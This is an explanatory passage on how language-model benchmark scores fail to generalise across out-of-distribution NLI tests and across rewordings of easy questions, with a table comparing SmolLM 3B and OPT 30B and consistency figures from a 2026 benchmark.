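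Some pairs of tests had more stable partial correlations. For HANS and ANLI, the partial correlation was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and fine-tuning data, and −0.02 in the other. SmolLM had higher partial correlations on average than an OPT model of similar size. All 21 of SmolLM's partial correlations were positive after fine-tuning on MNLI, but nine were negative after fine-tuning on SNLI.

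The evidence has several weaknesses. Many accuracies were close to the 50% expected from guessing, where a residual is mostly noise. OLMo2 13B scored only 61.2% on MNLI after fine-tuning on it, so its partial correlations describe a model that had hardly learned the task. Each correlation comes from only three runs, and *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* covers a single task because few others have enough OOD tests. The researchers couldn't determine whether the models had seen the test sets in pretraining.

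Partial correlations within a run matter mainly to developers choosing a checkpoint. The accuracies of finished models matter more to users and show a similar problem. This table compares two of the models after fine-tuning on MNLI.

| Test | SmolLM 3B | OPT 30B |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (ID) | 93.7% | 89.0% |
| SNLI | 94.8% | 86.8% |
| WNLI | 57.7% | 50.7% |
| SciTail | 52.6% | 74.7% |
| RTE | 68.4% | 71.2% |
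| HANS | 63.4% | 59.3% |
| ANLI | 62.9% | 53.0% |
| PAWS | 68.7% | 48.6% |
| Average of the seven OOD tests | 66.9% | 63.5% |

SmolLM has the higher ID accuracy and OOD average, as accuracy-on-the-line would predict. It is 20 points ahead on PAWS but 22 points behind on SciTail. Someone who chose by the average would be using a model that barely beats guessing on questions like those in SciTail. Averages over many OOD datasets, like those published for GLUE-X, can hide reversals of this size.

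### Consistency across versions of a question

Even a score for one narrow kind of question is an average, and a model may get the same question right in one wording and wrong in another. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) therefore tested 18 to 21 models on several wordings of each question from six benchmarks. It distinguishes ordinary accuracy from the share of questions that a model gets right in at least one wording. A model with 60% accuracy might answer 60% of the questions correctly in every wording, or it might answer every question correctly in only 60% of the wordings, in which case it isn't dependable on any of them.

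*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently leading models answer questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and across the variants in a family.

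Average accuracy doesn't determine the stricter score, the share of families a model gets entirely right. Suppose two models each answer 97% of questions correctly, and the questions come in families of four. If the first model fails every question in 3% of the families and makes no other mistakes, it gets 97% of families entirely right. If the second model's mistakes are independent of each other, it gets only 0.97⁴, or about 88.5%.

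The best models also differed more in consistency than in average accuracy. The top five were within about 2 points of each other on a single try, but their stricter scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. The difference in consistency matters more to someone automating a task that has to work every time.

These figures probably understate how consistent the models are on ordinary easy questions. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had failed in four tries, and selected for failures people would find surprising. The benchmark also has no declared ID distribution, so it measures sensitivity to small changes in a question without establishing that those changes are out of distribution.

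Failures were also uneven across subjects, with visual perception accounting for 73% of the wrong answers. More reasoning time helped far less on visual perception than on text and symbols. Someone who sends only text should therefore expect fewer such failures than someone who sends pictures, although the published average is the same for both.
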